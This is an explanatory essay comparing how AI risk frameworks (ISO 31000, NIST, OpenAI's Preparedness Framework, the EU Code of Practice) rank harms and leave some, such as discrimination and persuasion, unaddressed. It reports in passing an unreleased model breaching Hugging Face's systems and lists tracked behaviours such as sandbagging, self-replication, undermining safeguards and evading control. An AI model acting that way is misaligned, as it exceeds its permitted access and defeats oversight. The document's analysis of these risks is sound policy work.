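# How AI Risk Management Frameworks Rank Harms and Which Harms They Leave Unaddressed

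## What it means to rank AI risks

AI risk management means finding the harms an AI system might cause, judging how serious each one is, and deciding what to do about it. The companies that build AI models do this, and so do the hospitals, banks and public offices that use them. Much of this work is ranking, because no organization has the staff, money or time to deal with every possible harm. Organizations therefore deal with some harms first, others later, and some not at all.

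Suppose a city council buys an AI system to screen applications for housing benefit. The system may misread forms from people who write in a second language, flag honest applicants as frauds, leak applicants' medical details, or give them wrong information about the rules. Clerks may come to trust its results and stop reading the files. Attackers may break into the system. The clerks' jobs may get worse, and running the system uses electricity. The council has perhaps two people and a few months to examine these problems.

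Published lists of risks are far longer. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) started from an earlier review of 74 frameworks, which together documented 1,725 risks. Most of these fit into 24 kinds, from unfair discrimination and loss of privacy to AI-assisted weapons. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations* database holds more than 2,200 remedies.

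Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate the 24 kinds of risk on the list. Even assuming that governments and organisations take pragmatic precautions, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe within five years was above 5% for every kind. (Catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage.) The researchers caution that these figures summarise expert belief and are not calibrated frequencies. Still, the figures make it hard to shorten the list just by dropping risks as negligible.

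### The basic terms

A harm is a loss or wrong that a person, a group, an institution or the environment suffers. A risk is a possible harm, judged by how likely it is and how bad it would be. When the council's system wrongly refuses a family, that is a harm, and the chance that it will wrongly refuse another family is a risk. Writers for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University insist on a similar distinction between harms that have happened and "hazards", their word for possible future harm. They complain that AI governance often reduces hazards one technical component at a time, without anyone checking whether fewer people are harmed.

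Risk treatment is what an organisation does about a risk. The organisation can avoid the risk, reduce it, transfer it to someone else (such as an insurer) or accept it. Residual risk is the risk that remains after treatment. Risk tolerance is the level of risk an organisation or society is ready to bear.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the best-known American guidance on AI risk. One chapter, *Framing Risk* (2023), defines tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear risk in pursuit of its own objectives. But the chapter also acknowledges that residual risk directly affects users and the people and communities around them. The council therefore decides how many wrongful refusals it can tolerate, even though the applicants bear the consequences.

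### Where a harm can drop out

*Risk management* (2018), usually known as ISO 31000, is a common template for managing risk. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, wrote it for organisations of every kind, with no special attention to AI. It offers only guidance, and ISO says nobody can be certified for following it. The steps are to identify, analyse, evaluate and treat risks, then monitor the results, though ISO notes that organisations repeat these steps in practice.

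An organisation rules out some harms before it lists any risks, when it sets the scope of the exercise and the criteria for judging risks. If the council decides to examine the screening software but not how clerks use it, its list will omit the danger that clerks trust the software too much.

The next step is identification. ISO says its purpose is to find risks that might help or prevent an organisation achieving its objectives, and defines risk itself as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". This step can easily miss harms to people outside the organisation. If the council's objectives are faster decisions and lower fraud losses, wrongly refusing an applicant who never appeals affects neither. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre found in its 2024 brief, *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, that existing international standards tend to protect the objectives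 of organisations using AI, and that managing risks to those objectives is fundamentally different from protecting individuals.

This criticism of ISO's definition is fair, but it applies a little less to the rest of the document. ISO also tells organisations to draw on the views of stakeholders, who include anyone a decision affects, and to consider the biases of the people identifying risks. An organisation that counts fair treatment among its objectives will list unfair treatment as a risk, but each organisation chooses its own objectives before it identifies risks.

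A harm can score low at the analysis step because it is small or because nobody knows much about it. Saeri and colleagues summarise ISO 31000 as advice to rank risks by likelihood-weighted impact, but the standard lists likelihood and the size of the consequences among several factors to consider, and leaves each organisation to decide how to determine the level of risk. Scoring formulas vary a good deal. ISO acknowledges that highly uncertain events are difficult to quantify, and that this can be a problem when the consequences are severe. It also lets the depth of the analysis depend on the information and resources available. The council probably has years of figures on fraud and none on people who gave up halfway through the form. NIST warns that an inability to measure a risk does not imply that the risk is either high or low.

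In evaluation, the organisation compares the results with its criteria. ISO lists five possible decisions: "do nothing further", consider treatment, analyse the risk further, keep existing controls, or reconsider the objectives. So a harm that everyone has recognised and measured correctly can still receive no further action, because it falls within what the organisation tolerates. Suppose the council has set its limit for wrongful refusals at 3% of applications, and the system's rate is 2%. With 50,000 applications a year, the council could follow the procedure correctly and do nothing further about the 1,000 households wrongly refused.

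A harm can go unaddressed in two more ways during risk treatment. The organisation weighs the benefits of each option against its cost and effort, and may retain the risk "by informed decision" because the remedy looks too expensive. If no remedy exists, ISO instructs the organisation to record the risk and keep it under review. Another of ISO's options, sharing the risk through contracts or insurance, can protect people less than it appears to. Insurance may protect the council's budget, but it doesn't help a refused family unless the policy pays them.

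Monitoring is how a dropped harm gets back onto the list. ISO calls for it at every stage, and asks organisations to document the remaining risk and keep monitoring it. But monitoring can fail in the same way as identification, because people only see what they have decided to count. If the council tracks processing times and fraud but not successful appeals, the rate of wrongful refusals can double without anybody noticing.

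### The NIST framework and the case for triage

NIST's guidance, the AI Risk Management Framework, applies the same general approach to AI. As NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) explains, it is voluntary and meant for organisations of any size in any sector; a revision is under way. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the work into four functions:

- **Govern:** the organisation sets policies, assigns responsibility, and decides how much risk management its tolerance calls for.
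- **Map:** it describes the system's purpose and setting, writes down its risk tolerance, and identifies possible impacts on individuals, groups and society, with the likelihood and size of each.
- **Measure:** it chooses tests and metrics, starting with the most significant risks, and tracks the results over time.
- **Manage:** it decides whether the project should go ahead at all, puts the risks in order, and picks a response to those at the top.

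Governing applies throughout the other three functions. Otherwise, organisations may carry out the functions in any order and use only some of the categories within each.

NIST asks organisations to document the risks they will not or cannot measure, and the residual risks they pass on to buyers and users. An organisation that follows the framework closely may still leave out a harm, but these records can help readers find out what happened to it.

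In its chapter on framing risk, NIST argues for ranking risks because organisations cannot eliminate every incident and failure. An organisation that expects to do so will waste resources by allocating them badly. Risks also differ, so effort should follow the assessed level of risk and the potential impact of the system. As a rough starting point, NIST suggests that a system that learned from sensitive personal data, or whose outputs affect people, may deserve a higher initial priority than one that only exchanges data with other machines. Where risks are unacceptable, NIST advises stopping development until the organisation can manage them.

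The premise is reasonable, but it supports ranking risks without giving a reason to prefer one ranking to another. The organisation assesses the risks itself, and in NIST's wording, the most urgent attention goes to those "which the organization determines to be highest". NIST also says explicitly that it does not prescribe a risk tolerance. Two councils could buy the same screening system, and one could rank wrongful refusals above fraud while the other did the reverse. Both could document their reasons and be following the framework.

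NIST has a decent reason for not setting risk tolerances itself, which is that how much risk is acceptable depends heavily on the use. An error rate that nobody minds in film recommendations would be reckless in a medical device. NIST tells organisations to follow existing legal or professional limits and, where there are none, to define a reasonable tolerance themselves. It also admits that until the problem of specifying tolerances is solved, there may be settings where a risk management framework is "not yet readily applicable". This concession is larger than it looks, because new uses of AI are where one would expect settled limits to be missing.

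### Standards, company frameworks and laws

ISO 31000, a general standard, and NIST's framework both offer a procedure that any organisation may adopt or ignore without penalty. Frontier safety frameworks are narrower. AI developers publish them to address severe risks from their own most capable models. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares five of them, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta, with international standards. The companies name specific dangers and set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model triggers extra safeguards. But they often don't define risk or explain why they set a threshold where they did. The standards define their terms more carefully, but they are abstract and change slowly. Laws, unlike standards and company policies, are binding. The European Union's AI Act, in force since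 August 2024, requires developers of "high-risk" systems to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, whether or not those risks threaten the developer's own objectives.

Even a law can leave much of the ranking to those it regulates. The European Commission's *Article 9*, the Act's rule on risk management in its July 2026 version, allows a high-risk system to keep some residual risk if that risk "is judged to be acceptable", but does not specify who judges. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute writers, the Act largely trusts developers and deployers to do their own assessments, and requires outside checks only for certain safety-related products. European standards bodies are meant to fill in the detail. *AI Risk Management*, a draft from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), starts from risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which at least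 addresses the JRC's complaint about objectives.

### Two senses of "cannot be fixed"

When people say that an AI risk cannot be fixed, they may mean that the risk is irreducible or that the resulting harm is irremediable. A risk is irreducible if no available design change or safeguard removes it. A harm is irremediable if nobody can undo it or compensate for it once it has happened. Often only one of the two applies.

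The council's system will always misjudge some applications, however well its developers build it, so that risk is irreducible. Many of the resulting harms are still remediable, because the council can reverse the decision and pay the arrears. The risk of leaking applicants' medical records is reducible, since the council could remove it by never giving the system those records, but the harm is irremediable once strangers have copied them. A remediable harm can also become irremediable if the correction comes too late. If the family loses its home before the appeal succeeds, paying the arrears cannot undo the months in between.

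Irreducible risks and irremediable harms call for different responses. A risk is irreducible only if the system goes ahead, because ISO's options always include not starting or not continuing the activity. An organisation facing such a risk has to choose between accepting the remaining risk and giving up the project. Compensation and insurance lose most of their point when a harm is irremediable, so any protection has to come before the event.

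Irreducible risks can also rank low because they lack a remedy. NIST has organisations prioritise treatment by impact, likelihood, and "available resources or methods", so a grave risk with no known remedy may wait behind a milder one with a cheap remedy. This order makes sense for deciding what to treat first, since money spent on a treatment that doesn't work helps nobody. But readers of the finished list can't tell whether a low position reflects a small harm or a missing remedy unless the organisation has recorded the reason.

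The European Commission's text of Article 9 more clearly limits the whole duty to risks that developers can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through the system's design or through adequate technical information. Within that limit, it requires measures, where appropriate, against risks that developers cannot eliminate. A risk that neither design nor information can reduce is outside the article, however severe it is. The risk that clerks stop reading the files is a borderline case, because the developer can warn the council about it but cannot make the council hire enough clerks to read them.

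## How AI developers choose which risks to track

A frontier safety framework centres on a short list of dangers that leaves out most of what can go wrong with an AI system. The developer may well work on the rest elsewhere in the company, but usually without fixed thresholds or a published promise to hold back a model.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the criteria the company uses to choose which risks to track. It is the second version of a policy first issued in 2023, and a third is probably coming. After one of OpenAI's unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's own account, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), covers monitoring,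 alignment and security, and mentions no new kinds of harm. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety report from November, still uses the three categories from the 2025 framework.

### The five criteria

OpenAI starts from a definition of severe harm: thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. It then puts a capability on its list of "Tracked Categories" if the risk that the capability creates meets all five of these criteria:

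1. Plausible: there is an identifiable causal pathway by which frontier AI leads to a severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of a model's capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm".
3. Severe: at least one plausible scenario in the area would cause severe harm.
4. Net new: without frontier AI, and with the tools of about 2021, nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale or cost, or the particular kind of attacker in question could not.
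5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the severe harm at once, or it is inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

The three areas that currently qualify are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and "AI self-improvement", meaning AI that speeds up AI research, including research on itself.

Four of the five criteria mention severe harm, so OpenAI's definition of that term largely determines which risks qualify. The fourth criterion, net new, is the exception. It uses a fixed baseline, which is sensible because if OpenAI compared each model with whatever was available the month before, every model would add only a little risk, and the total could grow for years without any single release appearing to cause it.

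OpenAI keeps a second list, called "Research Categories," for capabilities that don't yet meet the criteria. The five categories are acting for long periods without human direction, deliberately underperforming on tests (known as sandbagging), surviving and replicating without human help, undermining safeguards, and helping to make nuclear or radiological weapons. OpenAI promises to study these, develop tests for them and publish summaries where feasible. But capabilities on this list must also be able to cause or contribute to severe harm.

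Tracking a risk category places demanding requirements on the developer. Under OpenAI's framework, a model that reaches the "High" threshold in a tracked category needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified what adequate safeguards would be. Astra was the first model to reach that level, when OpenAI rated it Critical for cybersecurity in September 2026, according to *Path to Astra*.

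By then OpenAI had already slowed down. In August it reported a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. It estimated that monitoring took roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. These measures were partly a response to the Hugging Face breach, not just a result of the framework. But one step followed directly from the cyber rating. Once OpenAI determined on August 7 that Astra might be Critical, it required monitoring whenever anyone ran the model with tools. Under the same framework, no finding about bias, however severe, would lead to comparable measures.

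### A biological weapon and a biased hiring tool

OpenAI's main biological worry is that a model could give a novice, meaning anyone with a basic technical background, enough help to make a known biological weapon. A more capable model might help an expert create a new one. The causal pathway is easy to describe because OpenAI divides making such a weapon into five stages (ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release), and a model could help at each. The risk is measurable in OpenAI's sense because experts have written test questions for all five stages, including questions on troubleshooting a laboratory process. OpenAI estimates that a new biological agent as bad as the worst known ones could kill millions, far above its threshold for severity.

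Biological weapons can meet the "net new" criterion even though they existed long before 2021. OpenAI counts an outcome as new if a given kind of attacker could not have achieved it before, so a novice being able to make a biological weapon would qualify. Biological weapons also meet the last criterion, because death cannot be remedied, and so they meet all five.

Suppose several thousand employers use screening tools built on the same model, and the model ranks applicants from one ethnic minority slightly below equally qualified people. This harm is plausible in the everyday sense of the word. Its causal pathway is shorter than the one for the weapon, since the model gives a lower score and the employer doesn't call. The harm is also measurable in the everyday sense, because a tester can submit pairs of identical CVs under different names and compare the scores, much as researchers have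 long done with human employers.

Bias in how an AI system ranks job applicants doesn't meet OpenAI's severity threshold, which counts only deaths, grave injuries and economic damage. A low ranking doesn't directly kill or gravely injure anyone, so the harm would have to reach hundreds of billions of dollars. If the bias cost a million applicants $10,000 each in a year, the total would be $10 billion, and it would take twenty years to reach $200 billion, about the least that "hundreds of billions" can mean. A reasonable estimate of the damage to the whole economy could be much lower, because the employers still hire somebody and most of the lost wages go to other applicants. The rejected applicants also lose a fair chance at a job, which OpenAI's definition doesn't count.

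The other two criteria are harder to judge. Discrimination by employers may not seem net new, since it long predates 2021 and some employers already used software to screen applicants by then. But OpenAI's wording also lets an outcome count as new because of its scale. When thousands of employers use the same model, they may all unfairly reject the same applicant for the same reason, which was hard to bring about when each employer had its own prejudices. If a known pathogen counts as net new because more people can now use it, discrimination on this scale arguably does too.

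The harm probably fails the fifth criterion too, though less clearly than it fails on severity. Applicants feel each rejection at once, but the total harm builds up over years. OpenAI could also argue that the harm can be remedied, because the developer can correct the model and courts can award compensation. These remedies would reach only some of the rejected applicants, since many will never find out why they were rejected.

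Not everyone would accept that discrimination falls below such a threshold. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed saw a real chance that unfair discrimination would cause a catastrophe on a similar scale. Their estimates cover a whole category of risk, not just one hiring tool, but OpenAI publishes no estimate for discrimination to compare with theirs.

OpenAI sets a high bar for tracking a risk so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size. It says its other safety work covers many harms below that bar, and it mentions research on preventing bias in its products. OpenAI may therefore still address a harm it doesn't track, but that harm has no threshold. For example, the public framework states roughly how much help with a biological weapon would stop OpenAI from releasing a model without further safeguards, but it gives no such level for biased rankings.

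### The case for a short list

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the first version of the policy, argues more fully for keeping the list short. OpenAI wanted to "go deep" in a few areas so that it could test for the worst cases it knew of. This testing is slow because testers may have to train a special version of the model to reveal its full ability in one field, and each field needs its own experts, tests and safeguards. OpenAI chose the entries as a minimal set of "tripwires", abilities that would have to appear before any catastrophe it could reasonably imagine. It conceded that the list was "almost certainly not exhaustive" and promised to keep looking for "unknown unknowns".

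Developers have good reasons to keep the list of risks they track short. Testing all 24 kinds of risk on Saeri and colleagues' list to the same depth would take 24 teams of specialists, and a company that tried it with its current staff would probably test all of them badly. A short list also makes it harder for a developer to hide a bad result among dozens of good ones.

The severity of a harm also affects whether a developer can wait for it to happen before responding. A developer can learn about biased hiring from complaints, audits and lawsuits, and then correct the model, but it can't learn about engineered pandemics that way. OpenAI notes in a footnote that past use of its models is an important source of information about existing risks, but that new risks may call for strong safeguards against harms that have never happened. If a company can prepare in advance for only a few harms,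 it makes sense to choose those whose first occurrence could be catastrophic.

The case for tracking only a few risks depends on how the developer handles the rest. Learning from complaints works only if someone collects them, has the authority to change the model, and does so before the damage is done. People who trust a developer's ordinary product teams to do this will find the short list reasonable, while others will object that the company has promised to act on harms that may never occur and has promised much less about harms that occur every day. OpenAI's framework doesn't resolve this disagreement because it covers only the tracked risks.

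The argument for focus also doesn't justify this particular list, since a list of three could just as well contain cyberattacks, manipulation and the failure of hospital systems. The choice depends on OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which the company defends with little more than the wish to set a high bar.

### When nobody has built a test

OpenAI says Meta's framework partly informed its own criteria for which risks to track. Meta's four criteria, published in February 2025, required an outcome to be plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI's list adds "measurable".

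Developers have an obvious reason to require that a risk be measurable before they track it. A threshold commits them to act when a model reaches a certain level, and they can't keep that commitment if nobody can tell whether the model has reached it. But a harm of any size can fail this criterion, perhaps because nobody has built a test for it yet or paid for one. NIST's warning that an unmeasured risk isn't necessarily a small one is especially relevant here, since the companies that decide what to track also fund much of the work on tests.

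For example, the 2023 version tracked nuclear weapons together with chemical and biological weapons, and in 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to the research list. The potential harm is clearly severe enough to track, but OpenAI says that crucial information is secret, so nobody can fully study the danger "outside a classified context". It also mentions physical obstacles, such as obtaining fissile material, which suggest that the risk is less likely, not just harder to test. OpenAI doesn't separate the two reasons, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to the move.

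By contrast, OpenAI made AI self-improvement a tracked category of its own in 2025, after including it in a category called "model autonomy" in 2023. It describes the danger as a "hard-to-track" acceleration in AI capabilities with "hard-to-predict" consequences, even though a risk has to be measurable to be tracked. OpenAI can measure earlier steps toward that danger, such as whether a model helps its researchers as much as a capable mid-career engineer would, and it uses them as a proxy for a harm it can't describe in much detail. This may well be the right decision, but it shows that OpenAI interprets "measurable" flexibly and will accept a fairly indirect indicator when it is worried enough about a risk.

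The criterion is less flexible in another respect, because it requires tests of capability. A capability test measures what a model can do when someone pushes it as hard as possible, whereas bias is a tendency in the model's ordinary behavior. Some harms occur outside the model. If the clerks in a benefits office stop reading the files, a test of the model alone won't detect it, since the cause lies partly in staffing and habit. OpenAI already includes a tendency on its research list, where sandbagging covers both the ability and the inclination to underperform, and it could include others.

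A developer that can't measure a harm can assume the worse answer rather than leave the harm out, and OpenAI sometimes does this when a test is inconclusive. If a model may be sandbagging, one of the company's proposed responses is to assume a conservative upper limit on its true ability. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* reports that the company has treated models as past a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. However, OpenAI does this for harms already on its list, and a harm without a test is less likely to be listed.

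### How persuasion left the list and half returned

Persuasion is the clearest example of a harm that OpenAI tracked, stopped tracking, and later had to deal with again.

In 2023 OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. It was worried that models could produce persuasive material at almost no cost, and it defined four levels of risk. At "low", a model's output was about as persuasive as a low-quality article. At "medium", it matched typical human writing, such as an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper, which would be useful to scammers and political campaigns. At "high", it was as persuasive as someone who could change opinion across a country. A "critical" model could persuade almost anyone to act against their natural interest, and OpenAI called this a potential weapon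 for controlling nation-states.

Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI could release a model only if its risk was "medium" or lower once safeguards were in place. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that the company's recent models had reached "medium" for persuasion by April 2025. If a model had scored one level higher, OpenAI would have had to reduce the risk before releasing it. OpenAI removed the persuasion category that April. The timing helps explain why people objected, though it doesn't prove that the company wanted to avoid the rule, and OpenAI gave other reasons.

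OpenAI gave two main reasons for no longer tracking persuasion as a risk category. The first was that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It pointed to its work with C2PA, a coalition that develops labels showing where digital content came from, and to its support for state legislation on the same subject. The second was that persuasion doesn't fit the framework's criteria or its definition of severe harm. A separate OpenAI announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), lists what would replace the category: the company's published rules for model behaviour, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations into misuse such as covert influence operations.

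Parts of the old category remain under other names. In 2023 it included tests for deception and for social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up access or information. The 2025 version puts deception under "undermining safeguards" and social engineering under long-range autonomy, both of which are on the research list. The main risk it dropped is the effect of persuasive AI on ordinary people's beliefs and politics.

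Fortune (2025) reported that several people praised OpenAI's update for its clearer risk categories, while others criticised the removal of persuasion. Shyam Krishna, an AI policy researcher, told the magazine that OpenAI seemed to be "shifting its approach". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was happy overall to see an update but accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". He was objecting to OpenAI no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models (models adapted with further training), not to the removal of persuasion.

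The blogger thezvi made the most detailed objection in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreeing that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion but denying that this lets OpenAI "off the hook". The post argues that if a model met OpenAI's own description of "critical" and could talk almost anyone into acting against their interests, no public response would be adequate, even one prepared in advance. It adds that a preparedness framework is meant to track such abilities long before they become a problem.

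Each side is right about different levels of the old scale. OpenAI's argument is good for a model that writes as well as a newspaper columnist. The harm depends on who publishes the material and how many people see it, and testing the model before release can't reveal either. The argument is much weaker for the two upper levels, because labeling a message as machine-written does little to protect people from a chatbot they already know is a machine and trust anyway.

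The appeal to severity also can't by itself explain why persuasion qualified under OpenAI's 2023 definition of catastrophic risk but not under its 2025 definition, because the two are nearly the same. Both set the threshold at hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or severe harm or death for "many individuals" in 2023 and "thousands" in 2025. The five criteria were new, and persuasion may well fail the one about instantaneous or irremediable harm, since opinions usually shift slowly and can shift back. But OpenAI doesn't say which criterion it had in mind.

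Thirteen months later, in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced its Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how the company meets its legal duties under California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. The older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for the most serious risks. The new document covers four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control over a model; and "harmful manipulation". OpenAI describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of human behaviour. Its examples include influence operations and interference in elections, so the category brings back much of what OpenAI had removed in 2025.

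The new framework also sets a far lower threshold. It includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. The biased hiring tool would still have trouble qualifying, because its $10 billion in annual losses come from millions of separate decisions rather than a single incident. Discrimination also isn't one of the four categories.

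OpenAI's new list includes harmful manipulation, but the company has no developed tiers for it. For the other three categories, OpenAI estimates the likelihood and severity of harm and sorts models into tiers, though the nuclear and radiological part is still under study. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" because the area is so new, and it repeats that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. OpenAI reviews the tiers in each category when it decides whether a remaining risk is acceptable, but it has none to review for manipulation yet. The document also doesn't specify a level of manipulative ability at which the company would hold a model back.

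The newness of the area seems unlikely to be the whole explanation. OpenAI published four levels of persuasion in 2023 and rated its models against them. It called those early thresholds speculative, and it may have since concluded that they measured the wrong thing. But it also describes most of its tiers for loss of control as exploratory, and it published three of them anyway.

### What other companies track

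The other large developers have similar lists. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has thresholds for help with chemical and biological weapons and for AI that speeds up AI research. Meta's 2025 framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers all of these risks, plus models that might evade human control.

AI developers disagree about whether to track persuasion as a risk. Anthropic left highly persuasive models out of its 2024 policy because it thought nobody understood the ability well enough yet. In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped the category, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework, with a threshold for models able to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. This doesn't guarantee a good test for manipulation, but it makes it difficult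 to argue that other developers cannot write a threshold for it.

Two companies also list more everyday harms. NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips used for AI and also builds models, includes unlawful discrimination at scale among its frontier risks, alongside cyberattacks and weapons. Cohere, which sells models mainly to businesses, includes unintended harm from ordinary use, such as discriminatory outcomes.

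Customers probably explain part of the difference. A bank that buys a model for sorting applications can be sued if the results are discriminatory, so it will ask its supplier about discrimination long before it asks about pandemics. These two frameworks show that a developer can list discrimination as a serious risk without abandoning the format, but they don't show that anyone is better protected as a result. A company can name a harm and then do little about it, as the manipulation category in OpenAI's newer framework suggests.

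SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, has made the broadest comparison. It scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria, and the median score was 18%. Nine of the twelve tracked only two to four areas of risk. SaferAI also found that companies gave weak reasons for the risks they left out, and that none had asked the public how much risk would be tolerable.

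The 18% score depends on criteria that SaferAI chose, and a strict examiner can give everyone a low mark. SaferAI also graded documents, so a company that does careful work but writes little about it would score badly, while one with a good drafting team might score better than it deserves. The finding about reasons is harder to dismiss, because a company that has thought seriously about leaving out a harm can easily explain why in a paragraph. OpenAI wrote such a paragraph about persuasion, which let readers see where the argument was weak. For discrimination, there is only the general remark that other safety work deals with lesser harms.

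OpenAI's account of its own procedure matches the finding about public input. In choosing which capabilities to track, OpenAI draws on its own research and, where it thinks this appropriate, on academics, independent experts, industry bodies and the US government. An internal Safety Advisory Group approves the description of each threat and recommends what to do about a given model. The company's leadership then decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. The newer framework adds that OpenAI "may" ask for input from experts and "other stakeholders". People who use the models, or who are affected by other people's use of them, have no defined role in either process. Critics argue more broadly that such lists exclude whole communities.

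The risk that OpenAI tolerates can also change with what its competitors do. If another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI reserves the right to relax its own requirements in that area. The reasoning is that safeguards at one company achieve less once the same capability is available elsewhere. OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met the conditions for this change: it must first confirm rigorously that the release has happened without comparable safeguards, judge that relaxing its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the competitor.

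## How governments add harms to the list and take them off

Governments also rank AI harms, both when legislators define the risks a law covers and when officials write guidance on how to comply. In July 2025, a new European Union code called on the largest AI developers to assess harmful manipulation, three months after OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion. An earlier draft had also required developers to assess discrimination, but the drafters dropped that requirement before finishing the code.

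### The European Union's Code of Practice

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models (models that can do many kinds of task, such as those behind chatbots) to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission wrote a Code of Practice that explains how to meet this duty. About 1,000 stakeholders took part, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). Signing the Code is voluntary, but developers who follow it are presumed to comply with the Act. The Act's obligations are binding, and the Commission set 2 August 2026 as the date it would start enforcing them with fines.

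Most of the argument over the Code was about the Act's definition of systemic risk. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable damage to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through products other companies build on the model. Non-discrimination is a fundamental right in EU law, so a widely used, biased model seems to fit most of this definition, but it is unclear whether its bias is specific to high-impact capabilities.

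In December 2024, the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) included "large-scale, illegal discrimination" among five risks that every signatory had to assess. The category covered a model's own tendencies but not deliberate misuse. Its examples included the widespread use of models in high-stakes automated decisions and a model that passes discriminatory patterns on to many products. These examples come close to describing the hiring tool that thousands of employers share.

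The drafters also published the considerations behind their choice. Some, like OpenAI's criteria, concern whether the harm can happen quickly and whether anyone can reverse it. Others are more practical, such as whether major international documents recognise the risk, whether the model's developer can assess it, and whether someone has already shown how to test for parts of it. A risk didn't have to satisfy all of these, so discrimination could make the list even though it usually builds up slowly.

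The third draft, in March 2025, moved discrimination to a list of optional risks that also included privacy, child sexual abuse material, major accidents, the environment and the stability of the financial system.

| Version | Risks every signatory must assess | Place of discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Second draft, December 2024 | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of human oversight; illegal discrimination | Compulsory |
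| Third draft, March 2025 | The first four, with "loss of human oversight" renamed "loss of control" | Optional |
| Final Code, July 2025 | The same four | An example to draw on when looking for further risks |

As a result of the move, the third draft required developers to define risk levels, including an unacceptable one, only for the four compulsory risks. Outside assessors had to examine only the risks that the developer had identified. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, pointed out in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that nothing required assessors to ask whether the developer had left something out.

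### The argument over the third draft

The drafters acknowledged that the optional risks were serious, but wrote that these risks were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". They named EU data protection law, the Digital Services Act, the Digital Markets Act and the AI Act's chapters on AI systems.

CDT found gaps in each of these laws. Most of the AI Act's rules on rights apply to finished AI systems rather than the models inside them, and a product can contain one of the most capable models without counting as high-risk. The Digital Services Act requires only platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess risks to rights, and the Digital Markets Act does not require any such assessments. Data protection law covers some models, but regulators decide case by case whether a model contains personal data.

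This shows that the other laws leave gaps, but not necessarily that the Code was the right place to fill them. The drafters have a decent case for leaving the hiring tool to other laws, because the AI Act treats recruitment software as high-risk and European employers were subject to discrimination law long before they used AI. Their case is weaker for a model used in thousands of small products that nobody classes as high-risk. No single product maker can see a pattern that runs across all of them, but the model's developer could test for it once.

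The drafters' side also argued that harms to rights arise more clearly in finished systems than in models, according to *Civil society's urgent warning*, an open letter to the Commission from 5Rights Foundation, Ada Lovelace Institute, Avaaz Foundation and others (2025). The organisations reply that training and fine-tuning shape these harms, and that the Act gives model developers duties regardless of any duties other companies have. The second draft had already suggested a middle position by accepting that a developer might be able to assess a risk without being able to reduce it. Discrimination is often such a risk, because a developer can run the test with paired CVs on its model but can't see what each employer does with the scores.

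The third draft also took the word "specific" to mean that a risk is systemic only if it comes from capabilities at the frontier. This counted against including bias, which is also common in older and weaker models. Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025), in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, answer that a systemic risk can arise simply because many people use a model. Caroli had worked on the Act as a European Parliament staffer, and the Act's lead negotiators made the same argument in a public letter. The critics could also cite recital 110, part of the Act's introductory text, which names harmful bias and discrimination when it explains systemic risk.

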